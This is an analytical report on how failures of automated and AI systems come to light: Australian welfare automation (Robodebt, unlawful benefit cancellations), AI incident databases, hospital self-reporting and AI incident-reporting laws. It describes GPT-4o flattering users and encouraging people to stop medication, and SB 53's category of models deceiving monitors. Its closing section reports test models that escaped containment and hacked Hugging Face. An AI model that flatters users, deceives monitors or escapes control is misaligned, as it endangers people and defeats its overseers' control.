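A barrister could have answered the main legal question without any of the withheld papers. The NSW Ombudsman got a barrister's advice on its state's automated debt system. In July 2017 the barrister Peter Hanks effectively answered the question for Robodebt, in the main lecture at a national conference on administrative law. He doubted that welfare law allowed averaging, criticised the Commonwealth Ombudsman's report for not asking whether it did, and suggested testing the scheme in the Federal Court. An official from the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office was due to speak at the conference the next morning about lessons from the investigation. As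 Hanks spoke, Human Services lawyers in the audience emailed his criticisms to their chief counsel, who told the head of the department that none of them were new.

The Solicitor-General advised the government in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging process broke the law. Prime Minister Albanese says in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* that the scheme ended in 2020, after a Federal Court ruling in late 2019.

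The Royal Commission thought the scheme would probably have ended if the minister for social services had sought legal advice in early 2017. Advice commissioned by the Ombudsman at that time would probably also have found the scheme unlawful. It is less certain that the government would have acted on the Ombudsman's advice, because the Ombudsman could only make recommendations. But publishing it would have given people with debts and their lawyers something to use in court two years sooner.

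Deception therefore explains only part of the failure. Investigators can't always tell that an official is lying, but they can avoid relying on that official to answer a legal question. The Royal Commission made five recommendations about the Ombudsman's office and its powers, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report* (2023). The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since implemented the Royal Commission's proposals to improve how agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

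### From "must" to "may"

The benefit cancellations happened under the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises people on unemployment benefits who don't meet conditions such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Contractors who help people find work record most failures. Someone who collects five demerits enters a "penalty zone", unless Services Australia decides the person couldn't meet the conditions. A further failure there costs one week's benefit, and a second costs two weeks'. After a third, the person loses the benefit, has to apply again and goes four weeks without payment.

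Until April 2022, an official who had established repeated failures had to decide whether the person had a reasonable excuse for the latest one. If not, the law required the official to impose the penalty. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, and officials also had to consider whether a penalty was appropriate, even when there was no excuse. A document explaining the change gave the example of someone who missed a morning appointment but attended later that day.

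The software had no step for this new decision. Once an official recorded that a person had no reasonable excuse for the third failure, the software cancelled the benefit automatically. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that officials had not considered the new question themselves either. The cancellations were therefore unlawful, even if officials would sometimes have reached the same result had they considered it.

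Nobody deliberately ignored the amendment. The employment department, which was responsible for the policy, wanted the law to reflect existing practice better and planned no changes to its processes. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew how the software worked. The lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the new wording, and did not consider how it would affect automatic cancellations.

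Services Australia came close to finding the problem a year before it began. In April 2021 its staff noticed that a draft of the bill no longer said "must", asked what the effect would be, and called it "critically important" to meet. The employment department replied that the bill was not intended to change any processes, which did not answer the question about the effect of the wording. The two agencies discussed the matter, and the Ombudsman found no evidence that Services Australia raised it again. The bill was large, and it went to parliament a month later.

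### Why the tests passed

The employment department found software errors in the system. The Ombudsman lists five, some of which had affected people since the system began in July 2018.

| Error found | What the software did | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Kept people in the penalty zone too long | 1,165, including those affected by the next error |
| June 2021 | Kept people in the penalty zone too long after a change of policy | Included above |
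| February 2024 | Failed to release people from the penalty zone after removal of a demerit, because of the earlier fixes | 73 |
| May 2024 | Put people in the penalty zone before their assessment was complete | 88 |
| September 2024 | Cut two days from the time people had to get back in touch before losing their benefit | Still under investigation in November 2024 |

In each case the software did something the department had not intended. A tester could find such an error by comparing what the software did with its business rules. The department tested whether the code and workflows matched those rules before releasing new versions.

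The automatic cancellations matched the business rules exactly. A tester might enter a third failure and record that the person had no reasonable excuse. The rules required the software to cancel the benefit, so when it did, the tester would record a pass. Thousands more tests would also pass, because the fault was in the rules, which were out of date. The Ombudsman's report on Robodebt had relied on business rules in a similar way.

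Somebody had to compare the rules with the amended law to find the error. Services Australia had a quality-checking system meant to check whether legislation supported its decisions. The Ombudsman thought this system was unlikely to have caught the cancellations, because the agency believed they were lawful. The agency's staff would have checked decisions against their own understanding of the law, which contained the same mistake as the software.

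A random-sample audit would have had the same weakness if the reviewers had worked from the agencies' guidance. Even if they had checked every cancellation, they could have approved nearly all of them. Reviewers who had read the amended section and looked for a record of the official's decision to cancel would have found the problem in the first case they checked, because that step was missing from every case.

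The people who lost their benefits had plenty of reason to complain, but little chance of finding this fault. Someone challenging a cancellation would probably have argued about whether they had a good excuse, because that was what the official had decided. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that Services Australia did not explain its penalty decisions well enough in writing, but even a good explanation of the official's reasons would not have mentioned a question that nobody had considered.

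### Fourteen months before the Ombudsman knew

After outside lawyers came across the problem in September 2023, the employment department took almost six weeks to formally request advice. It received a draft in March 2024, and the head of the department paused the cancellations on 4 July without a public announcement. The final advice came that September.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman accepted that it was unclear whether the department should have stopped the cancellations in September 2023, when it knew only of a risk. But the Ombudsman thought that once the department had the draft advice, it knew enough to act well before July. The published figures aren't broken down by month, but if the 985 unlawful decisions were spread evenly over the 27 months, the software made about 350 after the lawyers' warning, including about 130 after the draft advice.

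The department briefed the Ombudsman on 27 November 2024, almost five months after the pause. The Ombudsman thought the briefing should have happened in July, so that the office could handle complaints properly and look for related problems.

The 985 decisions affected 964 people, because some people lost their benefits more than once. The Ombudsman's report also mentions 45 people whose benefits the software cancelled after the pause. Those cancellations came under a different section of the law, for people who had not got back in touch within four weeks. The department did not pause cancellations under that section until 24 September 2024.

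The Ombudsman had less chance of finding this fault than the one in Robodebt. Welfare groups had warned for years about automation in the penalty system, but there is no sign that any told the office about this amendment before the department did. The office would have had to notice one changed word in a large bill and ask how the software handled it. It could have done so, since the law was public and it could have asked for a demonstration. After Robodebt, it also had good reason to watch automated welfare decisions. But it would have needed a routine for checking software whenever the law changed. For Robodebt, the legal question was already in its files in 2017.

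### What the investigations added

By the time the Ombudsman began work, the department already knew what the software had done and had stopped the cancellations. The Ombudsman's August 2025 report explained how two agencies had let them happen, drawing on emails and written answers that the public could not otherwise have seen, and formally found that the agencies had acted contrary to law. The employment department accepted all seven recommendations, including that cancellations of this kind should not resume until the law, the software and the agencies' procedures were consistent.

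The report drew attention to rules that the same 2022 law required the head of the department to issue. They were meant to protect people who used the department's digital services, covering matters such as bias and transparency. More than three years later, the rules did not exist because the department had postponed them to wait for a government-wide policy on automated decisions. A parliamentary committee had already urged the department to act in November 2023, so the Ombudsman was mainly adding pressure over a known problem.

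Other reviewers were examining the software. Deloitte, hired by the department, completed a review in June 2025 and found the system increasingly unstable. Deloitte could give no assurance about the system's decisions because the software's logic did not match the policy or the intention of the law. The Ombudsman relied on that review in its report and did not test the code.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report, in December 2025, found that First Nations people made up 46% of those who had lost their benefits, but 16% of those using the employment service. Nearly a quarter of those who lost benefits had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness. These figures don't establish that the software treated First Nations people differently from others who had reached the same stage, because the difference could have arisen earlier, for example when contractors recorded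 failures. The report also found that the agencies overturned many of the contractors' decisions, and that the department supervised the contractors poorly.

By 1 December 2025, the department had recommended compensation for 651 people, and 604 had received a total of about $873,000, an average of about $1,445 each. The Ombudsman judged this process unfair because it expected people to find old records to support further claims, even though the government had made the mistake. Affected people might have struggled to make that case individually. The Ombudsman had therefore found a new problem in the remedy, as well as explaining a fault that was already known.

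Both reports concentrated on the 964 people. The second also noted concerns about payments cancelled because recipients had not got back in touch, and cited a *Guardian* article on an analysis that estimated more than 300,000 unlawful cancellations. The Ombudsman made no finding on that number. If it is even roughly right, the two investigations examined only a small part of the problem in detail.

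The penalties returned in 2026. On 19 October, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) reported in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* that the department would resume cancelling benefits a week later. According to the Centre, the government had cancelled more than 80,000 payments in one year under the same rules before the pause. Nearly all of those cancellations must not have been among the 985 decisions the Ombudsman examined.

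The department said it was introducing "necessary IT changes" and "improved guidance and training" (Brookes, 2026, *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*). Welfare organisations on the department's advisory group replied that the department had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions. By 27 October, members of the Australian Unemployed Workers' Union were joining a statewide protest (Wardley, 2026, *Payment cancellations hitting local welfare recipients hard its claimed*).

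An outside reviewer could test part of the department's assurance by sampling the new cancellations for repeated failures and checking whether each file records the official's reason for choosing to cancel. A missing reason would suggest that the old fault remained. Finding a reason in every file would be weaker evidence that the fault had been fixed, because an official can select a standard phrase from a menu without considering the person's circumstances.

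## What AI incident databases record and what they leave out

An AI incident database is a public collection of reported AI failures. The main ones are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's incident monitor. They can't contain unreported failures, so they don't detect failures the way an audit can. Researchers and governments use these databases as evidence of how AI goes wrong, so they may overlook failures that the databases don't include.

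### How an entry gets in

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, whose website encourages people to do so "when in doubt". An editor then decides whether the report describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives editors five questions. Did a specific event happen? Did it involve an identifiable AI system? Is the same harm unlikely to have happened without that system? Did harm occur, or did something outside the system only just prevent it? Does at least one source support the main facts?

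If the answers are yes, the editor writes a short, neutral account, gives it a number and attaches the source. Later articles, lawsuits and official findings about the same event go under that entry. The editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true. They prefer the first source to be a public document that directly establishes the event, such as a court filing or an official investigation, followed by independent journalism. An ombudsman's report would therefore be a welcome source, but somebody has to notice and submit it.

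Some material that fails the test for an incident can be recorded as an "issue", meaning an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. Statistical studies count as issues if they report a pattern without identifying individual cases. This makes sense for a collection of events, but it means that the main result of a random-sample audit, an estimated error rate, would rarely count as an incident. The estimate of wrongly refused care in Medicare Advantage would not be an incident even if AI had made every decision, though the few refusals that the auditors described in detail might be.

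The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository has a wider scope, as its name suggests. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) states that the repository held more than 1,500 incidents and issues in 2024, and estimates that these were based on more than 10,000 media, research, legal and other reports.

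The OECD's AI incident monitor uses only news articles. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a commercial service, Event Registry, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor retrieves about 1,000 groups a day that have AI-related tags. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could have. The models then classify the individual articles, and the monitor gives the event the most common label among them. Software also compares each new event with existing entries to avoid duplicates.

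The process runs daily on events one to four days old. An article that comes out later is likely to become a separate entry by mistake. For now, an official review reaches the monitor only if a news outlet covers it. The OECD plans to accept submissions from the public and to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities.

### Counts and sources

In 2024 the AI Incident Database had over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports about them, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Undated slides on the website of NIST, the US standards agency, give a figure of 6,173 reports.

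*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merges all three collections and gives the best current total. After removing duplicates and OECD entries in which AI had not contributed to actual harm, it counts 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. Of these, 2,872 came from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and the other 6,129 appeared only in the OECD monitor. Since the monitor uses only news, at least 68% of the merged list depends entirely on journalists. No study appears to have sorted the other 2,872 by whether the information came from the press, an official review or the people affected.

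These totals count events, which can be almost any size. Robodebt, which affected hundreds of thousands of people, is a single entry in the AI Incident Database, and so is an episode in which reviewers put Australian grant applications into ChatGPT.

The mix of recorded events also differs from what review bodies examine. About 43% of the 9,001 incidents involve people misusing AI, for example to run scams or spread propaganda, while 13% are in a category that covers systems failing or behaving unreliably. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that incident databases miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking organisations and the kinds of harm that journalists report.

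### A search for five known failures

If the databases covered public-sector automation well, they should contain the failures that official reviews have documented. The table gives the results of a small search of the AI Incident Database.

| Failure | Official finding | Entry in the AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Ombudsman's report, April 2017 | Yes, public after the report |
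| Unlawful benefit cancellations | August 2025 | Absent from two pages where it would be likely to appear |
| NSW debt orders | Legal opinion published 2021, formal finding 2024 | None found in one web search |
| Overturned promotions | 2022 | None found in one web search |
| AI-written notes in veterans' hospitals | January and June 2026 | Not established |

The AI Incident Database's entry on Robodebt, *Australian Automated Debt Assessment System Issued False Notices to Thousands*, has 39 sources, all articles from news and magazine websites. Twenty are from *The Guardian* and nine are from the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster. Three of the articles cover the Ombudsman's 2017 report, but the sources include neither the report itself nor any tribunal ruling.

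The entry is dated 1 July 2015, nearly two years before the Ombudsman reported, but that date refers to the harm, not to when somebody recorded it. The AI Incident Database did not open to the public until around the end of 2020, after a court had ruled on the scheme. Journalists covered the failure much sooner, and the oldest article, published in 2016 before the Ombudsman opened an investigation, quotes students who said the government's sums were wrong.

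Robodebt's place in the database is debatable. An annotator who applied a definition of AI from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, noted that the scheme did not meet it and was probably plain automation. If editors apply the definition inconsistently, they may leave out a similar failure.

That might explain why the benefit cancellations are missing. In November 2026 the AI Incident Database's *Australian welfare recipients* page listed only Robodebt and a phishing campaign. The database's *Government of Australia* page includes a Deloitte report on welfare compliance because the report contained invented citations. This is apparently the review of the penalty system that the Ombudsman relied on. The database seems to have no entry for the 985 unlawful decisions the penalty system produced, though an editor could have filed them under another heading.

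The press covered the case months before the official finding, so lack of publicity was not the problem. The Commonwealth Ombudsman cites articles in *The Mandarin* from December 2024 and *The Saturday Paper* from February 2025. Their headlines mention a "welfare glitch" and illegal cancellations but not AI, so a person or program scanning the news for AI failures could have missed them.

The press did connect the other two Australian cases with AI. Information Age covered the debt orders, and Government News reported "unintentional issues" with AI in the promotion round. One web search for each case is weak evidence that the database lacks them. The veterans' hospitals case would probably count as an issue rather than an incident, because the inspector general did not identify an injured patient. The searches also do not show whether AIAAIC or the OECD has entries for any of the five cases.

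### Estimating what two lists both missed

When two lists of incidents are independent, the overlap between them gives an estimate of how many incidents are on neither. Suppose list A has 200 incidents, list B has 150, and 60 are on both. A then contains 60 of B's 150 incidents, or 40%. If A is just as good at catching the incidents that B missed, it contains 40% of all incidents, and the total is 200 ÷ 0.4 = 500. In general,

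total = (length of A × length of B) ÷ overlap.

The two lists together have 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 different incidents, so 210 are missing from both. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish are in the next.

The method undercounts failures if both lists depend on the same newspapers. Suppose there were 5,000 failures and newspapers reported 500 of them. A picks up 40% of the reported failures and B independently picks up 30%. The lists again have 200 and 150 entries, with about 60 in common, so the estimate is again 500, which is only the number of failures the newspapers reported. The other 4,500 don't affect the lengths of the lists or their overlap, so the estimate would be the same if there were 45,000 of them.

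The estimate can be too low even for the failures that newspapers reported, because both databases are likely to include the biggest stories. Suppose 100 of the 500 made front pages, and each database included 90 of those. A also included 110 of the other 400, and B included 60. The lists are still 200 and 150 long, but on average they would now share about 98 entries, and the estimate falls to about 308. That would imply the databases had missed about 55 incidents, when they had actually missed about 248 of the 500 that newspapers reported and all 4,500 that newspapers did not.

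Some errors push the estimate up by making the overlap between databases look too small. This happens if the OECD's software turns a late article into a separate entry, or if two databases describe one event so differently that nobody matches the records. Allmendinger and colleagues had a language model compare similar records and told it to keep doubtful ones apart, because a wrong match erases an incident, whereas a missed match leaves a duplicate. This rule is sensible for building a list but would inflate a two-list estimate. The databases are also not fully separate, because some records in one carry the identifier of an entry in another.

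With three or more lists, statisticians can correct for some of this dependence, but they can't count failures that had no chance of getting onto any list. The uncharged tax penalties had no chance of being listed until the inspector general's audit.

Random-sample audits would provide a more useful second list, because they select cases regardless of publicity. If audits had found 40 system faults and a database contained two of them, its coverage of such faults would be about 5%. The search for known failures is a crude version of this check, with far too few cases. Suppose the database contains one of the four Australian failures. Even if the four were a random sample, its coverage of similar failures could be anywhere from about 1% to 81%. The four were not a random sample, however. All were already public, and Robodebt was a national scandal.

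### Where databases do better

AI incident databases cover any organisation that gets into the news, while ombudsmen and inspectors general mostly examine government bodies and the companies that government pays. Allmendinger and colleagues found that OpenAI, which does not file with the US securities regulator, was linked to more incidents than any company that does, except Alphabet. The databases can also include a scammer's fake video, which involves no official decision that an ombudsman could review.

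Incident databases are also faster. The OECD monitor can list an incident within days of the first news story, whereas the inspector general's study of insurers came out nearly three years after the refusals it examined. But news coverage can start long after the harm does. The benefit cancellations had begun more than two years before the press articles that the Ombudsman cites. Only 4,276 of the 9,001 merged incidents have records that show when the harm began, so for more than half, the records can't show how long the failure went unnoticed.

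The databases also use one set of categories for many countries, while review bodies' powers and publication formats differ from country to country. The OECD labels each entry with the country where the event happened, and ranks news outlets within each country when choosing articles to summarise. The shared categories and country labels allow rough comparisons of the kinds of incident that occur in different places. Comparing the number of incidents is riskier, because a country with a larger press may report more of them.

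### Collecting reports about one system

Proposals from 2025 and 2026 would collect accounts from the people affected, without waiting for a journalist to report an incident. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose that an organisation invite everyone affected by one chosen AI system to report bad experiences. The organisation would combine the reports over time, look for patterns, and act when it found certain ones. It could be the system's developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a government office or a charity.

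The model is partly the US system for reporting vaccine side effects. One report of heart inflammation after vaccination proves little, since people also develop it for other reasons. If reports are more frequent than the illness's usual rate would suggest, officials investigate that vaccine and side effect. By contrast, an AI incident database mixes events from thousands of unrelated systems, and Dai and colleagues point out that users can do little with it beyond counting news events by type and severity.

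One of their examples is software that drafts notes from medical appointments. Clinicians would send in the draft, their corrections and any comments, and the hospital might learn that the tool tends to make mistakes when a patient takes medicine on a schedule. It could then tell the developer and warn its staff. The veterans' hospitals had no such arrangement.

Dai and colleagues also describe what happens without a formal system. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users complained online that it flattered them, agreed with conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. The company withdrew the update about a week later. This fault was easy to notice, affected nearly everyone and made for entertaining posts. Complaints about a fault that affected only a few people and was dull to read about might never have spread.

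A test for patterns can be simple. Suppose a hospital normally receives 20 reports a month about medication errors in AI-written notes, and receives 40 in the month after a software update. If reports arrive independently at the usual rate, the chance of 40 or more is about 1 in 19,000, so something has probably changed. The cause could be the update, a staff email reminding people to report, or heavier use of the tool. Before attributing the increase to the update, the hospital would need to read some of the reports and check how many notes the tool had written.

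Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A hospital that checked 50 kinds of error every month, and reacted to any result with less than a 1 in 20 chance of arising by luck, would get two or three false alarms a month from a tool that had not changed. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but delay the discovery of small problems.

In 2025, Longpre and colleagues set out a legal and policy framework for disclosing flaws in AI systems, and Gailmard and colleagues drew lessons from reporting systems in fields such as public health and transport. Dai and colleagues distinguish their proposal from programmes that pay people to find flaws, which typically handle each report separately.

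In mid-2026 they knew of no public scheme like the one they propose in mainstream use for AI. Such a scheme, like any complaints channel, would do little for people who did not know that software had harmed them. An outside organisation would also struggle to calculate a rate from the reports, because it would need to know how many people had used the system, and often only the company knows that.

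## What organisations report about their own failures

An organisation usually has better records of its own failures than any journalist or auditor. Here, "self-reporting" means disclosing those failures, whether voluntarily or because a law requires it. Measuring how much an organisation leaves out requires a list of its failures that does not depend on its reports. The best such measurements come from US hospitals, and they concern harm from medical care in general, not from AI.

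### 299 harmed patients' records

In *Adverse Events in Hospitals*, HHS OIG (the inspector general that audited Medicare Advantage refusals) examined a random sample of 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. Nurses searched each patient's records for signs of possible harm, such as a note about a fall. Doctors then read the records the nurses flagged, and those of anyone who had returned to hospital within 30 days, and decided whether medical care had harmed the patient. They counted harm even if nobody could have prevented it.

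A quarter of the patients had suffered harm, some more than once, and the doctors found 299 harm events. About half of the harmed patients had a serious event, meaning one that prolonged their stay, caused permanent harm, required life-saving treatment or contributed to their death. The doctors judged 43% of the events preventable.

The inspector general then asked the hospitals whether each event appeared in their incident-reporting or other surveillance systems. In 2023, 154 hospitals answered for 266 of the events, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The hospitals had captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%. Their answers about the other 16% were too unclear to classify.

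The 49% could therefore be too low or too high. If the hospitals had captured every event for which they gave an unclear answer or no answer, they would have missed about 44% of the 299 events. If they had captured none of those events, they would have missed about 69%. The events were also almost five years old when the hospitals were asked about them, so some of the staff involved had probably left.

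Hospitals were no more likely to record serious harm events in their systems than temporary ones. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* reports that teaching hospitals missed 62% of events and other hospitals 46%, possibly because teaching hospitals provide more complex care.

HHS OIG's earlier study, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), found that hospitals missed 86% of events. The fall from 86% to 49% suggests that hospitals have improved, though staff may not have become much more willing to report. The 2012 study looked for events in incident-reporting systems, which rely on staff to write reports. The later study also counted other surveillance, and hospitals had found most of the captured events by reviewing medical records or through systems that monitor patients in real time.

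### Why the events were missing

This study counted an event as missed by the hospital if it had not reached a system for tracking harm, even if a nurse had noticed it and treated the patient. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* lists the reasons staff gave.

| Reason | Share of missed events |
|---|---|
| Staff did not consider the event harm | 46% |
| Hard to distinguish from the patient's illness | 20% |
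| Not standard practice to record it | 16% |
| The system should have captured it | 8% |
| The harm appeared after the patient left | 4% |

Fierce Healthcare gives 18% instead of 16% for standard practice, which makes little difference to the pattern.

An organisation can fail to report an event because nobody noticed it, because someone noticed it but did not classify it as reportable, or because someone knew it was reportable and withheld it. The first and third reasons in the table, which cover 62% of missed events, are mostly classification failures. Staff often regarded the harm as a known complication or side effect, and several hospitals required reports only of events that led to serious injury or death. Missing harm that looked like the original illness, or that appeared after the patient had gone home, is closer to a failure to notice. The 8% could have any of the three causes.

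None of the listed reasons amounts to withholding, but a hospital that had hidden an event probably wouldn't admit it in a government survey. The study is therefore much better evidence about the first two causes than about withholding.

The 2012 study found a similar pattern. Staff had not considered 61% of all events reportable. Another 25% were of kinds they commonly reported but had not reported on that occasion.

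Patients were unlikely to fill the gap, because hospitals had told them about only around a third of the harm events.

### From the hospital to the authorities

Hospitals must report some kinds of harm to outside authorities. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, requires reports of certain infections, and hospitals that don't routinely report them can lose part of their payments. As of October 2018, 26 states and the District of Columbia also required reports of specified events, often the most serious.

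*Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (HHS OIG, 2025) compared each of the 94 captured events with the rules on external reporting. Hospitals were required to report fifteen of them to an outside authority and had reported five.

| Duty | Events hospitals had to report | Events they reported |
|---|---|---|
| To the infection-tracking system, under CMS rules | 9 | 4 |
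| To a state | 8 | 1 |
| Either or both | 15 | 5 |

Two events fell under both duties, so the first two rows add up to 17. With only 15 events, the true reporting rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%, if they were a simple random sample. The inspector general also counted "don't know" as not reported, so hospitals may have sent a few reports that nobody could trace five years later.

The cases suggest that classification was a problem here too. One hospital did not report an infection because its staff thought the patient had arrived with it, but the reviewing doctors found it had developed more than three days after admission. In another case, a patient died after surgery for dying intestinal tissue was delayed by five days. The hospital's staff could not confirm whether anyone had told the state.

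This part of the study covers only events that hospitals had captured, and an event missing from a hospital's own system is unlikely to reach a regulator. If hospitals captured 35% of reportable events and reported a third of those, authorities would learn of roughly 12% of reportable events. The earlier research gives a similar figure. State rules covered 35 of the 293 harm events it examined, and hospitals reported three to state systems.

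HHS OIG concluded from the earlier figures that hospitals were mostly failing to identify events, rather than identifying them and neglecting to report them. The unidentified events included some that nobody noticed and others that staff knew about but did not think of as reportable. A regulator could reduce the second group, but not the first, by defining more clearly what should be reported.

### Falls that appeared in somebody else's records

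Some of the same office's studies are much larger because auditors could find events in billing records instead of reading each patient's file. Nursing homes must record falls with major injury in regular resident assessments, and Medicare separately receives a bill when a fall puts a resident in hospital. The auditors compared the assessments with the bills.

HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* found that homes did not report 43% of the falls that led to hospital stays. NursingHome411's *Senior Care Policy Briefing* (2025) puts this at nearly 18,400 of 42,000 falls between July 2022 and June 2023. Home health agencies did worse, failing to report 55% of such falls, according to HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* (2023).

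A broken hip is hard to mistake for the normal course of care, so narrow definitions of harm probably explain less here than they did in hospitals. Nursing homes also have a motive to leave falls out of their assessments, which CMS uses to calculate the fall rates it publishes for people choosing a home. The homes with the lowest published rates were the least likely to have reported the falls that the auditors found.

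Suppose one home has 10 serious falls and reports 9, while another of the same size has 15 and reports 6. Families comparing the published rates would choose the second home, which is more dangerous. The study doesn't establish how many homes omitted falls deliberately, since careless record-keeping would have the same effect on the rates.

The auditors could measure the omissions because the nursing home did not control the hospital's bill. A regulator that receives only the organisation's own reports has nothing to compare them with.

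### Reporting laws for advanced AI

California was the first US state to require developers of the most advanced AI models to report serious incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026 and applies to "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

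Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents. Three of them require actual harm:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), resulting in death or injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

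The fourth kind of incident occurs when a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. It does not require an injury. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, late amendments restricted some of the categories to incidents that result in harm.

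The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may review reports from the public. The reporting rules, which Counsel Stack reproduces in full, do not require the office to look for unreported incidents. They also exempt the reports from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't check them for omissions. From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary without developers' names. A low total in that summary, like a low number of complaints, would not prove that failures were rare.

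Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries might alert officials to a danger before an incident occurs, but the developers write them too.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Polk reports that Governor Kathy Hochul first signed the bill in December 2025, then signed the final version on 27 March 2026 after negotiating changes. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when they determine that one has occurred, according to Hochul's signing memo, which appears in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Because the developer's own determination starts the 72 hours, the deadline may be less strict than it sounds beside California's 15 days.

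If a model escaped its developer's controls on 1 March and the developer's lawyers decided on 1 June that this was a critical safety incident, a reporting deadline counted from that decision would fall on 4 June, 95 days after the escape. California's deadline runs from "discovering the critical safety incident", which leaves some room for argument about whether the period starts when the developer discovers the event or only once it also discovers that the event qualifies.

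New York will have a new office within its Department of Financial Services to assess large developers, according to Greek News USA's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill*. That office may be better able to find omissions than one that only receives reports, depending on how it works. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also enacted a law with incident reporting.

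California and New York both considered requiring independent audits, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that neither final law includes them. A draft of California's SB 53 would have required developers to undergo yearly audits from 2030, according to a state Assembly committee.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate reporting rules for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" uses such as hiring. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Companies that provide high-risk systems must report serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit is ten days for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The high-risk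 rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most duties for these systems.

The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader than California's. It includes serious harm to one person's health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a hiring program that unlawfully discriminated could qualify even if it injured nobody. But the company would first have to learn about the discrimination, which no single rejected applicant can see. The Commission can demand documents about general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself, and national authorities can inspect high-risk systems. Officials can use these powers to look for omissions, but there is no guarantee that they will.

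### Crash reports for automated vehicles

US crash reporting for automated vehicles is older than these laws. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required it since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The order covers driverless cars and cars whose software steers and controls speed while a human supervises. Manufacturers and operators must report certain crashes if the software was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, they must report the most serious crashes within five days and many lesser crashes of driverless cars monthly.

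These deadlines begin when the company has notice of the crash. A driverless taxi operator usually knows about a crash at once, because it monitors its cars. A manufacturer may never hear about a crash involving a privately owned car that sends back little data. NHTSA warns that such differences affect the number of crashes each company reports, so the figures are a poor basis for ranking companies by safety.

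NHTSA has found incomplete reports. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. In September 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty and accept closer supervision. Two months later, it admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation.

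Cruise's staff knew about the dragging, and the company had already reported the crash, so it withheld the information rather than failing to notice or classify it. The accident happened in public, with witnesses and video, which made the omission much easier to expose.

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla after receiving reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. Tesla attributed the delays to a data collection problem that it said it had fixed. Regulators can spot a late report by comparing the crash date with the filing date. If a company never files a report, regulators need another source to learn of the crash, such as a police record or an insurance claim.

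### Two disclosures by OpenAI

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment onto the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that no disclosure rule applied and that OpenAI itself revealed the incident. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

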